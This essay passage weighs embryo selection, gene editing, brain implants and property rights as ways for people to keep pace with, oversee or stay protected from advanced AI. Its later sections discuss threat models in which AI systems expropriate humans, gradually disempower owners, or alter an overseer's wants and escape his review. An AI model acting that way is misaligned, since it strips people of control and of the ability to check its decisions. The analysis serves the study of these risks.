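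All these gains are projections, since the oldest children chosen by polygenic score have barely started school. Genomic Prediction announced the first such baby in 2021, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. Many couples will also gain less than the table suggests. Ten embryos is a good result for IVF, and if the best of ten fails to implant, the second best has an expected gain of 4.8 points instead of 7.3. The 0.45 comes from people of European ancestry, and the predictor's effect is about 66% as large in African Americans.

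Lack of demand may not be what stops biological enhancement from keeping pace with AI. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly when selecting embryos* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

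Much larger gains would need many more embryos. Researchers hope to make eggs and sperm from ordinary body cells, which would remove the limit on how many eggs a woman can supply. But choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten only raises the gain from 7.3 to 12 points. Iterated embryo selection, which *New Paper* (2013) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) discusses, would be more powerful. A laboratory would pick the best embryo, grow eggs or sperm from its cells, combine them with those of another selected embryo, and choose again, fitting several generations of selection into the time before one birth. Nobody has done this with humans. Without it, Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

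### Embryo editing and gene therapy

Editing could in principle go further than selection because it can introduce genetic variants that neither parent carries. An edit made early enough reaches every cell of the future body. The first babies with edited DNA, Lulu and Nana, were born in China in 2018. *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement* (2019) lists risk, lack of necessity and poor consent among the reasons people condemned the experiment. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, judged the standard editing method still too unsafe for embryos that would become children. Columbia's gentler technique reduces the safety problem but is not ready for reproductive use either.

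No one has measured a gain in intelligence from editing an embryo. Extending lifespan at least has an animal precedent. Scientists engineered the Methuselah mouse to live twice as long as an ordinary mouse, and Savulescu, in *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, cites it as a reason to take radical enhancement seriously. Scientists still do not know which genes to change to raise intelligence. Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's child*, adds that researchers would need a long time to find out whether a change had worked. AI may design a better gene editor in a week, but researchers would still have to wait for the child to grow up to see the results.

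Gene therapy in adults would avoid that wait, which makes it the most attractive route in theory. Doctors already use it to treat some inherited diseases, but as an enhancement it is the least developed of the four, because it changes only the cells it reaches and the brain has already formed by adulthood. Sparrow concludes that meaningful genetic enhancement will probably require editing embryos. If he is wrong, much of what follows about delay would need revising, but so far no one has measured a cognitive gain from gene therapy in healthy adults.

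### How much time a one-off gain buys

A child whose parents select an embryo in December 2026 will be born in the autumn of 2027 and could start work around 2047, or several years later as a scientist. Most large language models use the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. Everything built on it since has taken less than half the time this child will need to reach adulthood. By Epoch AI's rough odds, there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence before the child starts work.

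Suppose, however, that enhancement worked at once and on adults. It would still only postpone the problem. Take a job that a person and a machine do equally cheaply today, and suppose enhancement makes the person four times as productive. She can now do each task at a quarter of her old cost. If the cost of machine work halves every year, the machine is half as expensive after one year and a quarter as expensive after two, at which point it has caught up with her. In general,

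time bought = H × log₂(R)

where H is the time in which machine costs halve and R is the factor by which enhancement raises productivity. With H at one year, a tenfold rise buys about three years and four months, and a 20% rise buys about three months. Even 20% may be generous for seven IQ points.

Slower AI progress would lengthen these times in proportion. If machine costs halved only every five years, the fourfold rise would offset ten years of falling costs and the 20% rise about sixteen months. To keep pace permanently, people would have to keep improving as fast as machines get cheaper. Even if every generation were four times as productive as the last, with 25 years between generations, productivity would rise by less than 6% a year, while matching an annual halving of machine costs would require a rise of 100% a year.

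No cost halves forever, and 21 years of annual halving would make machine work about two million times cheaper, which is a lot to assume. If costs levelled off while enhanced people were still competitive, a one-off gain could protect their wages permanently. The calculation shows that enhancement can't keep up if machine costs fall steadily, but how long they will keep falling is an open question.

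It also assumes that people and machines are substitutes, meaning that either can do the other's work. Suppose instead that a pharmacist has to approve every prescription an AI system prepares. Cheaper AI then means more prescriptions for her to approve, and a pharmacist who can check 20% more of them is worth at least 20% more for as long as the arrangement lasts. In work like this, AI progress raises the value of enhancement instead of reducing it. It could also widen the gap between enhanced and unenhanced pharmacists. The growth models disagree about how long such work would last.

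Some defenders of enhancement would not want it to go faster. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, starts from the philosopher Nicholas Agar's worry that radical enhancement would cut people off from their past selves and values. To address this, Brennan proposes one moderate step per generation, with a public decision before each step and the option of stopping. At 7.3 points a step, and assuming the gains simply add up, four generations would raise average IQ by about 29 points in roughly a century. This pace gives people time to notice mistakes, but it is far too slow to keep up with AI, so anyone who wants enhancement for that purpose has to give up most of Brennan's safeguards.

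### The enhanced rat race

Even if AI stood still, enhanced people would face competition from people with newer enhancements. Sparrow calls this an "enhanced rat race". His argument holds only if enhancements improve about as fast as consumer electronics, so that the best available looks clumsy within five years, and if people cannot update the ones they have. They could not update anything done to them as embryos, and perhaps not implants that work only if the brain develops with them. Under these conditions, a child conceived in 2035 would outclass one conceived in 2030, and a child conceived in 2040 would outclass both.

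Today people spend perhaps 20 or 30 years near the peak of their powers relative to others. Sparrow thinks an enhancement rat race could compress this to two or three years in their early twenties. After that they would watch younger people take the best positions, regret being born too early, and struggle even to understand those much younger. Someone who never learned to read because an implant supplied everything directly would be worse off than an unenhanced person once the manufacturer closed. A longer life would mean more years spent out of date. Free enhancement for everyone would not solve this, since the state would have to upgrade the whole population every few years, including people whose enhancements cannot be upgraded.

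Parents would still have good reason to enhance their children, because an unenhanced child would be even further behind. Sparrow therefore sees a collective action problem, in which families' sensible individual choices lead to a result most of them would have voted against. He thinks it may be rational to ban enhancements that cannot be updated.

Savulescu replies with a hypothetical case in which editing raises life expectancy from 80 to 160 years now, and to 320 years for children conceived a decade later. He would be furious to be denied 80 extra good years so that nobody would have to envy those who got 240. Refusing a benefit to some because others will get a bigger one is levelling down, which he considers wrong. He also argues that envy and regret depend partly on how people choose to respond, and that governments could distribute enhancements fairly. *Embracing Human Obsolescence*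 adds that any rapid technological change makes things obsolete, whether or not it involves enhancement. Sparrow replies that workers can retrain when their skills become obsolete, but they cannot be conceived again to get newer enhancements.

Savulescu is persuasive about lifespan, because living for 160 years is worthwhile even if other people live longer. His example is a weaker answer to Sparrow's point about jobs and power. If everyone competing for a job becomes cleverer, there is still only one job, and a person whose enhancements are a decade old may not get it. Sparrow accepts that people with outdated enhancements could share in the extra wealth, through taxes or because clever colleagues make everyone more productive, but he doubts that this would make up for their loss of standing.

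The speed of progress he assumes is the weakest part of his argument, at least for genetic enhancement. He doubts it himself, but adopts it because enthusiasts for enhancement also rely on it. Embryo selection offers single-digit gains that nobody has yet confirmed in a grown child, which is far short of the progress phones have made. AI comes much closer to the speed he describes. In 2047, an enhanced worker may be threatened more by that year's software than by people born in 2032.

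### Whether enhanced people would become a separate species

Stephen Hawking feared that unimproved people would be unable to compete with "superhumans" and would die out or become unimportant. Kornienko examines one version of this fear, that enhanced people would become a separate species, and finds it very unlikely.

Two people typically differ at about 3 million positions in their DNA. A modern human and a Neanderthal differ at about three times as many, yet humans and Neanderthals had fertile children together. Kornienko sets a deliberately low bar for a new species, 6 million differences, and doubts that enhancement would come near it. Parents would also choose different traits, such as musical talent, strength or kindness, so enhanced people would not resemble one another genetically.

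Reproductive isolation is a bigger obstacle. Two groups usually become separate species only if something stops them from having children together for long enough. Kornienko guesses that this might take a thousand years, even with gene editing to speed it up. But some finches in the Galápagos became isolated within two generations because hybrids with unusually large beaks failed to attract local mates. Enhanced people might likewise find everyone else unattractive, but she expects that some would marry out anyway. Gene editors could make the two groups unable to have children together, for instance by changing how sperm and egg recognise each other. But this would severely handicap the child and bring no benefit, so she thinks only a totalitarian state could impose it.

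Kornienko argues well against the fear that a new species will replace ours, but her argument gives much less reason to think that unenhanced people will stay important. A group can lose its place without being biologically distinct, as hand-loom weavers did. She accepts that greater inequality is the most realistic of the dangers she considers, though she expects prices to fall and access to spread. Intermarriage would also spread the gains. A parent passes on half of their genes, so a child of one selected and one unselected parent would inherit on average about half of a 7-point gain. Enhanced and unenhanced people would then belong to the same families, with no clear line between them.

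### The hope that smarter people could make AI safe

Some people instead want enhancement because they doubt that today's researchers can solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, and hope that more intelligent people could. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has called for a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI and supports using the time to make people more intelligent. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's project to advocate embryo editing has the same aim.

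This plan does not require humans to outwork machines. It also makes better use of small gains, because slightly raising an average greatly increases the number of extreme cases. If IQ follows a normal distribution, about 32 in a million ordinary children would have an IQ above 160. If selection raised the average by 7.3 points, about 140 in a million would, after accounting for the slightly smaller variation among selected children. If alignment depends on a few hundred exceptionally intelligent people, a few million selected births might supply them, and far fewer births might be enough if the parents were also exceptionally intelligent.

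The halt would have to last until at least the late 2040s, and probably longer, since the children would need to finish their training and then solve the problem. Without a halt, they would be ready too late to influence the most important decisions. A halt would also be hard to enforce. Gene therapy that worked in adults would shorten the wait by two decades, so advocates of this plan have a reason to fund research on it despite its poor prospects.

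More intelligence might also make matters worse. In 2013 MIRI was unsure whether iterated embryo selection would help or harm. A smarter humanity might be wiser and more likely to build safe AI. But MIRI thought that work on powerful AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safety, so having many more clever researchers could speed up work on powerful AI more than work on safety. A halt would reduce this risk only while it lasted, and each year it would have to restrain more people who could get around it.

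The children would also have their own plans. Parents can choose an embryo with a high score, but they cannot make the child grow up to care about alignment, and the most gifted might prefer number theory or a well-paid job at an AI company. Sparrow, following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, worries that genetic enhancement blurs the distinction between people and products. This worry applies especially when adults have children to solve a problem that the adults could not solve themselves. Savulescu would reply that manipulating an embryo is not manipulating a person, and that parents can still treat the child as an end. On his view, parents may hope that a clever daughter will work on AI safety, as long as she is free to refuse.

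## Whether people joined to AI would still be the ones deciding

If biology is too slow to keep up with AI, people could try joining with AI instead. Elon Musk founded the brain-implant company Neuralink partly for this purpose. In *Transcript for Elon Musk*, an August 2024 conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says its long-term aim is a closer symbiosis between people and AI, achieved by passing more information between them each second. Otherwise, he says, an AI that can communicate at trillions of bits a second will find a conversation with a person "like talking to a tree". In a 2017 essay on merging with AI, Sam Altman counted both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot as ways to do it. He thought a merger was probably the best available outcome, because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict.

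The argument claims that a faster link between brain and machine would make the pair competitive with AI working alone, and that the human would then govern the pair. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because the pair could be competitive even if the AI made the decisions.

### What implants could do by late 2026

In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person with a Neuralink implant. In the operation, described in Vance's *The Merge*, a surgeon opened his skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement. Arbaugh moves a cursor by thinking about where he wants it to go. Neuralink had 21 participants by January 2026, and its October update reports a record of 11.32 bits per second, set with software trained on 50,000 hours of brain recordings. By November the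 company had more than 30 participants and the American regulator's permission for a pivotal trial, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The device is still experimental, but a pivotal trial can support a later application to sell it.

Other implants decode speech. Electrodes pick up brain activity as the patient tries to talk, and software turns it into words. On 28 October 2026 Neuralink published early results from its speech study, VOICE. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that one participant with ALS, a disease that gradually takes away movement and speech, reached 75 words a minute in the first week. The software chose from a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got 5.8% of the decoded words wrong. Neuralink did not specify the task, which matters because reading a given sentence aloud is easier than holding a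 conversation. The study is to have about six participants, and its main purpose is to check safety over 12 months.

A Stanford team had reached 62 words a minute in 2023 with a vocabulary of the same size, but with an error rate of 23.8%. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute.

A different implant, made by researchers at the University of California, Davis, provides better evidence about daily life. Its user, Casey Harrell, also has ALS and joined the trial in 2023. *Behind the Paper*, an account he wrote with one of the researchers, describes almost daily use for nearly two years. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports a total of 3,800 hours of use and adds that Harrell works full time and doesn't need a researcher present. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* notes that such devices had previously shown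 promise in laboratories, so the main advance is long-term use at home.

These implants restore abilities that illness or injury took away. None of the patients is an enhanced person by the definition used here, since nobody has yet used an implant to communicate faster than a healthy person can talk. Musk wants to give paralysed patients a higher data rate than anyone has naturally.

### Why a wider channel does not speed up thinking

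A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To convert speech into bits per second, one can use

rate = words per minute × letters per word × bits per letter / 60

English is predictable, so its letters carry less information on average than the roughly 4.7 bits each would carry if all 26 were equally likely. After "q" a reader expects "u", for example, so the "u" carries almost no information. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a normal range of 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter, with 1.3 as one measured value. At five letters per word, 75 words a minute is 6.25 letters a second, which is between 6 and 9 bits per second, or about 8 at 1.3 bits per letter.

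This is close to an estimate for human behaviour in general. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed how much information people put out in different activities and found that the rate was typically about 10 bits per second. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* lists speaking, reading, typing, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube among the activities. Zheng and Meister count only what changes the outcome of a task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, a typist's choice of key counts as information, but small variations in how the finger reaches it do not.

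| | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford speech implant, 2023 | 62 | 5–8 |
| Neuralink speech participant, 2026 | 75 | 6–9 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 13–20 |
| Human behaviour, Zheng and Meister | – | about 10 |
| Neuralink record, October 2026 | – | 11.3 |

The comparison is rough because the figures for speech depend on how predictable English is and Neuralink's record depends on the company's own test. Still, all the figures in the table are within a factor of four of each other.

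Devices can already carry more than this. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports over 200 bits per second for the company's own implant on a benchmark it designed. A surgical team in Michigan has since implanted the first permanent version, with 421 electrodes, in a patient, according to Neuroscience News' *Clinical Trial Tests Fully Implantable BCI for Advanced ALS*. But a person can use that capacity only if they have that much information to send.

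Suppose an accountant thinks for ten minutes about whether to accept a client's claim, then takes about 19 seconds to speak a 50-word answer. An implant that sent the answer instantly would let her finish about 3% sooner. A paralysed colleague who thinks for just as long, but spells out words with an eye tracker at ten a minute, needs another five minutes to give the same answer. An implant that runs at 75 words a minute would cut those five minutes to 40 seconds, and his total time from 15 minutes to under 11. The same device can therefore transform a patient's life while doing almost nothing to make a healthy person more competitive.

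A wider channel into the brain would not help much either. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that one retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate the total from all the senses at about a billion. An AI with an ordinary screen can therefore show its user far more than she can act on.

Sauerbrei and Pruszynski dispute the figure of 10, objecting that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they think occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system. They may well be right, and a future implant might use this capacity for unconscious control to let someone operate several robotic arms gracefully. It would help less with setting a budget, which takes deliberate thought. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* raises a more serious uncertainty by pointing out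 that the existing estimates all come from people acting through a natural body. Nobody knows whether someone who grew up with a direct link would learn to make decisions faster.

In 2024 Musk suggested that implants might reach a million bits per second within five years, about 88,000 times Neuralink's 2026 record. He conceded that people would probably become far more verbose, just as programs grew bloated once computers had plenty of memory. If so, much of the extra bandwidth would be used to say the same things at greater length.

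The pair could still speed up if the AI did the thinking and the person only approved the results. If the person never interfered, the pair would be as fast as the AI alone. So the first claim can be true without an implant, but each gain in speed made this way leaves the person deciding less.

### Evidence from people who already work with AI

Musk supports the second claim with an analogy to the brain. The cortex, which plans and reasons, is much more intelligent than the older limbic system, which he associates with drives such as hunger and sex. Yet much of the cortex's effort goes into satisfying those drives. In his view, phones and computers already form a third layer that serves the other two, and AI might do the same, with humans as its "source of will".

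The cortex and the limbic system share a body, though, so both die if it starves. An AI has no such stake in its user. The limbic system also doesn't reliably control what people do, since some keep to a diet despite being hungry. And keeping someone happy is different from obeying them. A cat's owner may be much cleverer than the cat and work hard to keep it comfortable, but the owner decides where they live and whether the cat has kittens.

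Experiments with human and AI teams give a more direct test, at least of whether the human part improves the result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

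The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%. Together they were right 69% of the time, which was worse than the AI alone. In another, classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. People who knew the subject better than the AI could apparently tell when to trust it. If that pattern holds, human partners become a handicap in each kind of work at about the time AI overtakes them, and competition gives firms a reason to remove them.

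These experiments are now mostly of historical interest because they predate today's AI agents and mainly involved single decisions. They also measured accuracy rather than authority. A patient who refuses an operation that an AI correctly recommends makes the pair less accurate, but she still makes the decision.

Newer evidence comes from programming. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is good evidence that people were still involved at a leading AI company in late 2026, but weaker evidence that they will stay involved, because the company needed them for what its models could not yet do alone. The 88% figure also combines changes where an engineer chose what to build with changes where an engineer only fixed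 a detail.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is reassuring about quality, but a firm reverses only the mistakes that somebody notices. If developers spent no more time on review than before, each change got half as much of their attention.

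### Approving one decision in a hundred

The nephew in the imagined town directs several hundred AI systems through his implant. Suppose they make 10,000 decisions a day for his clients, such as whether a payment counts as a business expense, and he approves 100 of them. In an eight-hour day he can spend nearly five minutes on each of those 100, but he would have less than three seconds per decision if he tried to check all 10,000.

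How many bad decisions he can catch depends on which 100 he reviews. Say 1% of the 10,000 decisions made each day are bad, which makes 100. If he checks a random sample, he will find one on average, and the other 99 will go through. If the AI instead sends him the decisions it rates as least certain, he might see 80 of the bad ones. But then he relies on those ratings, and an AI that applies a tax rule wrongly may rate every one of those decisions as certain.

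He could check 80 flagged decisions and 20 random unflagged ones a day. After 50 working days he would have checked 1,000 unflagged decisions. If all of them were sound, he could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the unflagged decisions were bad. That could still mean 30 bad decisions a day, but he would know roughly how far to trust the flags.

All this takes very little bandwidth. An approval or rejection carries at most one bit, and if he approves 99 of the day's 100 requests, his verdicts carry about 8 bits in total. The participant in Neuralink's speech study sent about 8 bits every second. In principle, a slow human could govern a very fast machine if he knew when to stop it, since an order to stop needs only one bit.

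Whether the nephew is in control also depends on who chose his systems' aims, so the fraction of decisions he approves doesn't settle it. The head of a large company personally makes far fewer than one in a hundred of its decisions, but people still consider her in charge because she chose what the company is for. If the nephew chose what his systems should aim at, such as the fewest disputes with the tax office instead of the lowest tax bill, the 9,900 decisions he never sees still serve his purpose, as long as the AI really pursues it. If the software's maker chose the aims and he cannot change them, he could approve all 10,000 decisions and still only be checking how well they serve the maker's aims.

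He also needs to be able to undo what goes wrong. He can correct a misclassified expense next month, but he may not be able to recover money sent to a fraudster. He could insist on approving every irreversible decision beforehand and check only a sample of the rest. Reversing the whole arrangement is harder. He can switch the systems off, but that is not a practical option if his clients would leave within a week for a firm that kept its own running.

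Understanding is probably the hardest condition to meet. He can judge an expense claim in five minutes, but for a complicated merger between two clients he would depend on the AI's summary. If he cannot tell a good decision from a bad one, he will end up approving everything, and the firm would run the same way without him.

A faster link doesn't improve his choice of goals, his sampling or his ability to reverse decisions. An implant that enhanced his thinking, by improving his memory or reasoning, might help him understand more, but no implant today does that for healthy people. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) mentions work on an artificial hippocampus that might let people with severe memory impairment form new memories.

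Implants could also weaken the nephew's control. Neuralink is developing one that restores sight by stimulating the brain directly, so information will pass into the brain as well as out of it. Turner and Schneider describe the fear that governments or companies might hack people's thoughts or cut off their access to their own implants. If an AI could change what the nephew wants, his wants would no longer be an independent check on it, and he could not easily tell that they had been changed.

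### Whether the person would survive the merger

So far the nephew is still the same man, with a device in his head. The philosophers Turner and Schneider imagine a merger that goes further. In 2045, a clinic sells a package called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to remote computers over five years. They object that the customer may not survive, even if nothing goes medically wrong.

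Whether people joined to AI would still be the ones deciding depends on what a person is, and philosophers disagree about that. If people are essentially their brains and bodies, someone who replaces their brain with electronics dies. If people have souls, their survival depends on whether the soul stays. If they are essentially their memories, beliefs and character, they could survive in a computer, although a drastic enough change of personality might still end them. If the self is an illusion, there was no self to survive even before the replacement.

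Supporters of merging mostly prefer a version of the psychological view. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks. The pattern remains while the water constantly changes, just as he remains while the molecules in his neurons change within a month. If he is a pattern, he can continue in silicon.

*Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), Schneider's essay in Nautilus, answers its title question using the plot of Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to scan his brain and move him into an android body. After the scan he is still in the machine and still ill, while an android with all his memories begins a new life. Both have Jake's pattern, but they are two people, so the pattern alone cannot make someone Jake. Schneider suggests that a person must also follow a continuous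 path through space and time. By that test, only the man in the scanner is Jake, and the android is a replacement, as any upload made by copying would be.

The natural reply is to replace the brain gradually. If surgeons exchanged one small part at a time, there would never be two Jakes, and he would follow a continuous path. This deals well with the duplication problem, but it doesn't refute the view that people are their brains. On that view, Turner and Schneider point out, so little of the biological brain would be left at some stage that the patient would have ended his life without meaning to. He might not notice, and neither would his family, because whoever was left would have his memories and claim to be him. Kurzweil's comparison with the replacement of molecules in neurons doesn't settle the matter either, since a neuron with new molecules is still a neuron.

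No one knows whether electronics can support conscious experience. Schneider proposes testing this by using a chip to replace tissue in a part of the brain involved in consciousness, then asking the patient whether some part of their experience has disappeared. A reported loss would be good evidence that the chip doesn't support that experience, but a report of no loss would be harder to interpret, because a chip that imitated the old tissue well enough might produce the same reports without any experience. Even a successful test would not show whether the conscious being was still the original patient.

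A different reply draws on the idea of the extended mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a mind can include things outside the skull. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He uses it as other people use their memory, so Clark and Chalmers count it as part of his mind. If they are right, people have long been merging with their tools and have survived. Turner and Schneider add that Otto may not even depend on an outside device, since the notebook belongs to his own cognitive system. By the same reasoning, an AI could be part of the nephew, and its decisions would be his.

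This would make the second claim true almost by definition, but the notebook is a poor model for an AI that makes decisions. Otto wrote the entries himself and believed them when he wrote them. The nephew has never seen 99% of what his systems decide, and some of it might appal him. Turner and Schneider discuss a milder case, the lifelog, a device that records a person's experiences and arranges them into a story. On one view, people partly make themselves by telling their own life story, so it matters who tells it, and a story that a device composes is closer to biography than autobiography. An AI that decided for the nephew and then supplied him with reasons would raise the same doubt about whether his choices were his own.

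Turner and Schneider don't claim to know which theory of the person is true. They recommend that regulators require clinics to tell customers about the dispute, much as patients see a counsellor before genetic testing, and that AI devices supplement healthy brain tissue without replacing it. Current implants only add electrodes to the brain, so they already largely follow the second recommendation. That recommendation seems sensible, given how much a customer would lose by being wrong about the theory. But it also limits how much merging could help people compete, because someone who keeps her whole brain will still need ten minutes to think over a client's claim.

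## Whether property, votes and equal rights would protect people who stay unenhanced

Some people will stay unenhanced because they refuse implants or are already adults when useful gene edits arrive. The woman in the imagined town can't compete with her neighbours, but she owns a house and some shares, and she has a vote and equal legal rights. These protections depend on other people upholding them. She keeps her house because courts, police and neighbours treat it as hers, and they might lose their reasons to do so once enhanced people and AI displace the unenhanced.

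### Living on property in an economy run by others

Robin Hanson thinks those reasons could survive. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree needs the locals to sell things cheaply and to obey the law, so that nobody robs her, but she doesn't need them to share her values or want her skills. If robots settle disputes with people under the same law they use among themselves, they can't easily rob people without weakening the rules that protect their own property. Hanson expects people's "retirement income" would then buy a comfortable, if not central, place in a very rich world.

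*The Age of Em* applies the idea to uploads by comparing biological humans to pensioners. Workers today don't kill pensioners and divide up their savings, partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on, and partly because they have personal ties to pensioners. Hanson admits that the comparison is imperfect, since workers expect to retire themselves while uploads don't expect to become biological humans. He replies that uploads would also retire and would then be vulnerable in similar ways. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* he recommends that people and machines live intermingled under the same institutions, so that many natural alliances include both.

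In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works at an AI company, gives a newer version of the argument that property rights would protect people. Alaskans own about a trillion dollars' worth of property, and the other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would worry about losing their property next, and would stop working and investing. If AI systems could own property, they would have the same reason to leave people's property alone. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes a similar proposal, but Assadi notes that it relies on AI systems wanting to buy human labour, while his is meant to work even if people contribute nothing.

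His main evidence is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized industry and requisitioned crops. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation probably explains only part of the collapse.

Daniel Filan (2026), who interviewed Assadi on the podcast AXRP, doubted that robbing people who produce nothing would frighten anyone else. He thought AI systems that do useful work could feel safe if only those who don't were robbed. Assadi answered that AI will keep improving, so each system can expect to become useless one day while still owning what it earned.

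This answer may work even better for enhanced people. If Sparrow is right that enhancements go out of date within a few years, an enhanced woman of 25 knows she may be uncompetitive at 35, so she has a selfish reason to support rules that protect outdated people. She may also have unenhanced parents she wants to protect. But the fear of being next doesn't restrain people who are sure they could never belong to the group they rob. Someone whose parents edited her as an embryo can fall behind, but she can't become unenhanced, so she might not worry about a law aimed only at the unenhanced.

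Even a small risk of expropriation per generation adds up quickly if the new agents live much faster than humans. The economist Bryan Caplan made this objection in a debate with Hanson on Econlib (2016). If each generation of uploads had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, Caplan put the risk at about 40% per calendar year, because uploads would live through millennia in that time. His figure implies roughly a hundred generations a year. Hanson's summary for MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, gives a typical upload speed of 1,000 times human speed. At 25 years to a generation, that makes 40 generations and an 18% risk each year, or 87% over a decade. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" for the year or two that the upload era might last. Caplan's calculation also assumes that the risk is the same in every generation, though a rule that has lasted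 a hundred generations is probably sturdier than a new one.

### How owners can lose without theft

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, expects people to lose control even if nobody steals their property. His main example is the landed aristocracy, which held most of the capital and dominated politics before the Industrial Revolution. Factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment, which should have favored those who already had money. Yet within one or two centuries the aristocracy was at best a minor power, even in countries that had no revolution.

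One reason is that the best investments were in new businesses. Industrialists started with a single mill or mine and reinvested their profits, while most aristocratic wealth stayed in land. Investors can't solve this problem by buying a share of everything, because they can't buy shares in companies that don't exist yet, and fast-growing companies often need little outside money. An index fund today has the same problem because it holds mostly established firms.

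Landowners also couldn't charge industrialists the full value of their land. Everyone knew roughly what a field yielded, so a landlord could take nearly all of a tenant farmer's surplus as rent. But he had no idea what a cotton mill on the same field would earn, so the mill owner kept whatever it earned above the rent. AI agents that understood their business better than human investors did could keep and reinvest part of the gains, if they could own property.

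Millidge argues that even if only 1% of the value leaks to newcomers each time, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically. The size of the leak matters a great deal, however. Suppose people start out owning everything and the economy doubles again and again. During each doubling, a fraction L of the gains on people's capital goes to AI agents, who reinvest it at the same rate of return. After n doublings,

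people's share = (1 − L/2)^n

If people lose 1% of the new value each time the economy doubles, they still own 95% of the economy after ten doublings. If they lose 50%, they own less than 6%, but they are still about 58 times richer than at the start because the economy is 1,024 times as large. Millidge guesses that incumbents lost at least half of the new value in the Industrial Revolution. He accepts that nearly everyone might live in great abundance while people's share of the economy shrank.

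This is in tension with Assadi's proposal. Giving AI systems property rights might make them less likely to take people's property by force, but it would also allow the leak. Assadi expects AI to end up controlling most property anyway, because it will earn more and invest its earnings. His proposal is therefore meant more to keep people alive and protect what they own than to preserve their share of all property.

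Caplan thinks owners would still be in charge. He wrote on Econlib that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, nobody would call them marginalised, even if none of them ever ran a company. In the later exchange he added that nobody feels sorry for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't assemble cars. Millidge answers that owners often have little say over managers, who know far more about the business. An investor with small stakes in thousands of companies has little reason to study any one of them. With AI managers the gap in knowledge would be much wider. Shareholders could still sell their shares, but they couldn't tell whether a board's plan was good, so they could lose practical control long before they lost formal ownership.

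David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, uses the English aristocracy as a warning. He told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that, as far as he understood, the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while their society became much richer. He thinks people might live well for a long time as owners of a machine economy they don't understand, but would be in danger later, when land or energy ran short. A family living on an acre might then look "criminally decadent" if the same resources could support millions of digital minds. He isn't certain of this, and he finds it plausible that people could collect a small rent forever.

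The aristocrats' fortunes varied more than this comparison suggests. The Grosvenor family, headed by the Duke of Westminster, still owns large parts of Mayfair and Belgravia, which were mostly fields when the family acquired them in 1677. Owners of farmland did much worse. Cheap American grain cut their rents from the 1870s, and in 1894, after many more people had gained the vote, Parliament introduced a new tax on estates at death, which it later raised repeatedly. Owning the right scarce asset helped a great deal, but owners also needed a government willing to let them keep it.

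Most unenhanced people own little property. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that inequality could grow without limit once robots can replace all labour. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* raises the prospect of a static society with a locked-in ruling caste. Secure property rights would protect that caste well but do little for unenhanced people who lived on wages.

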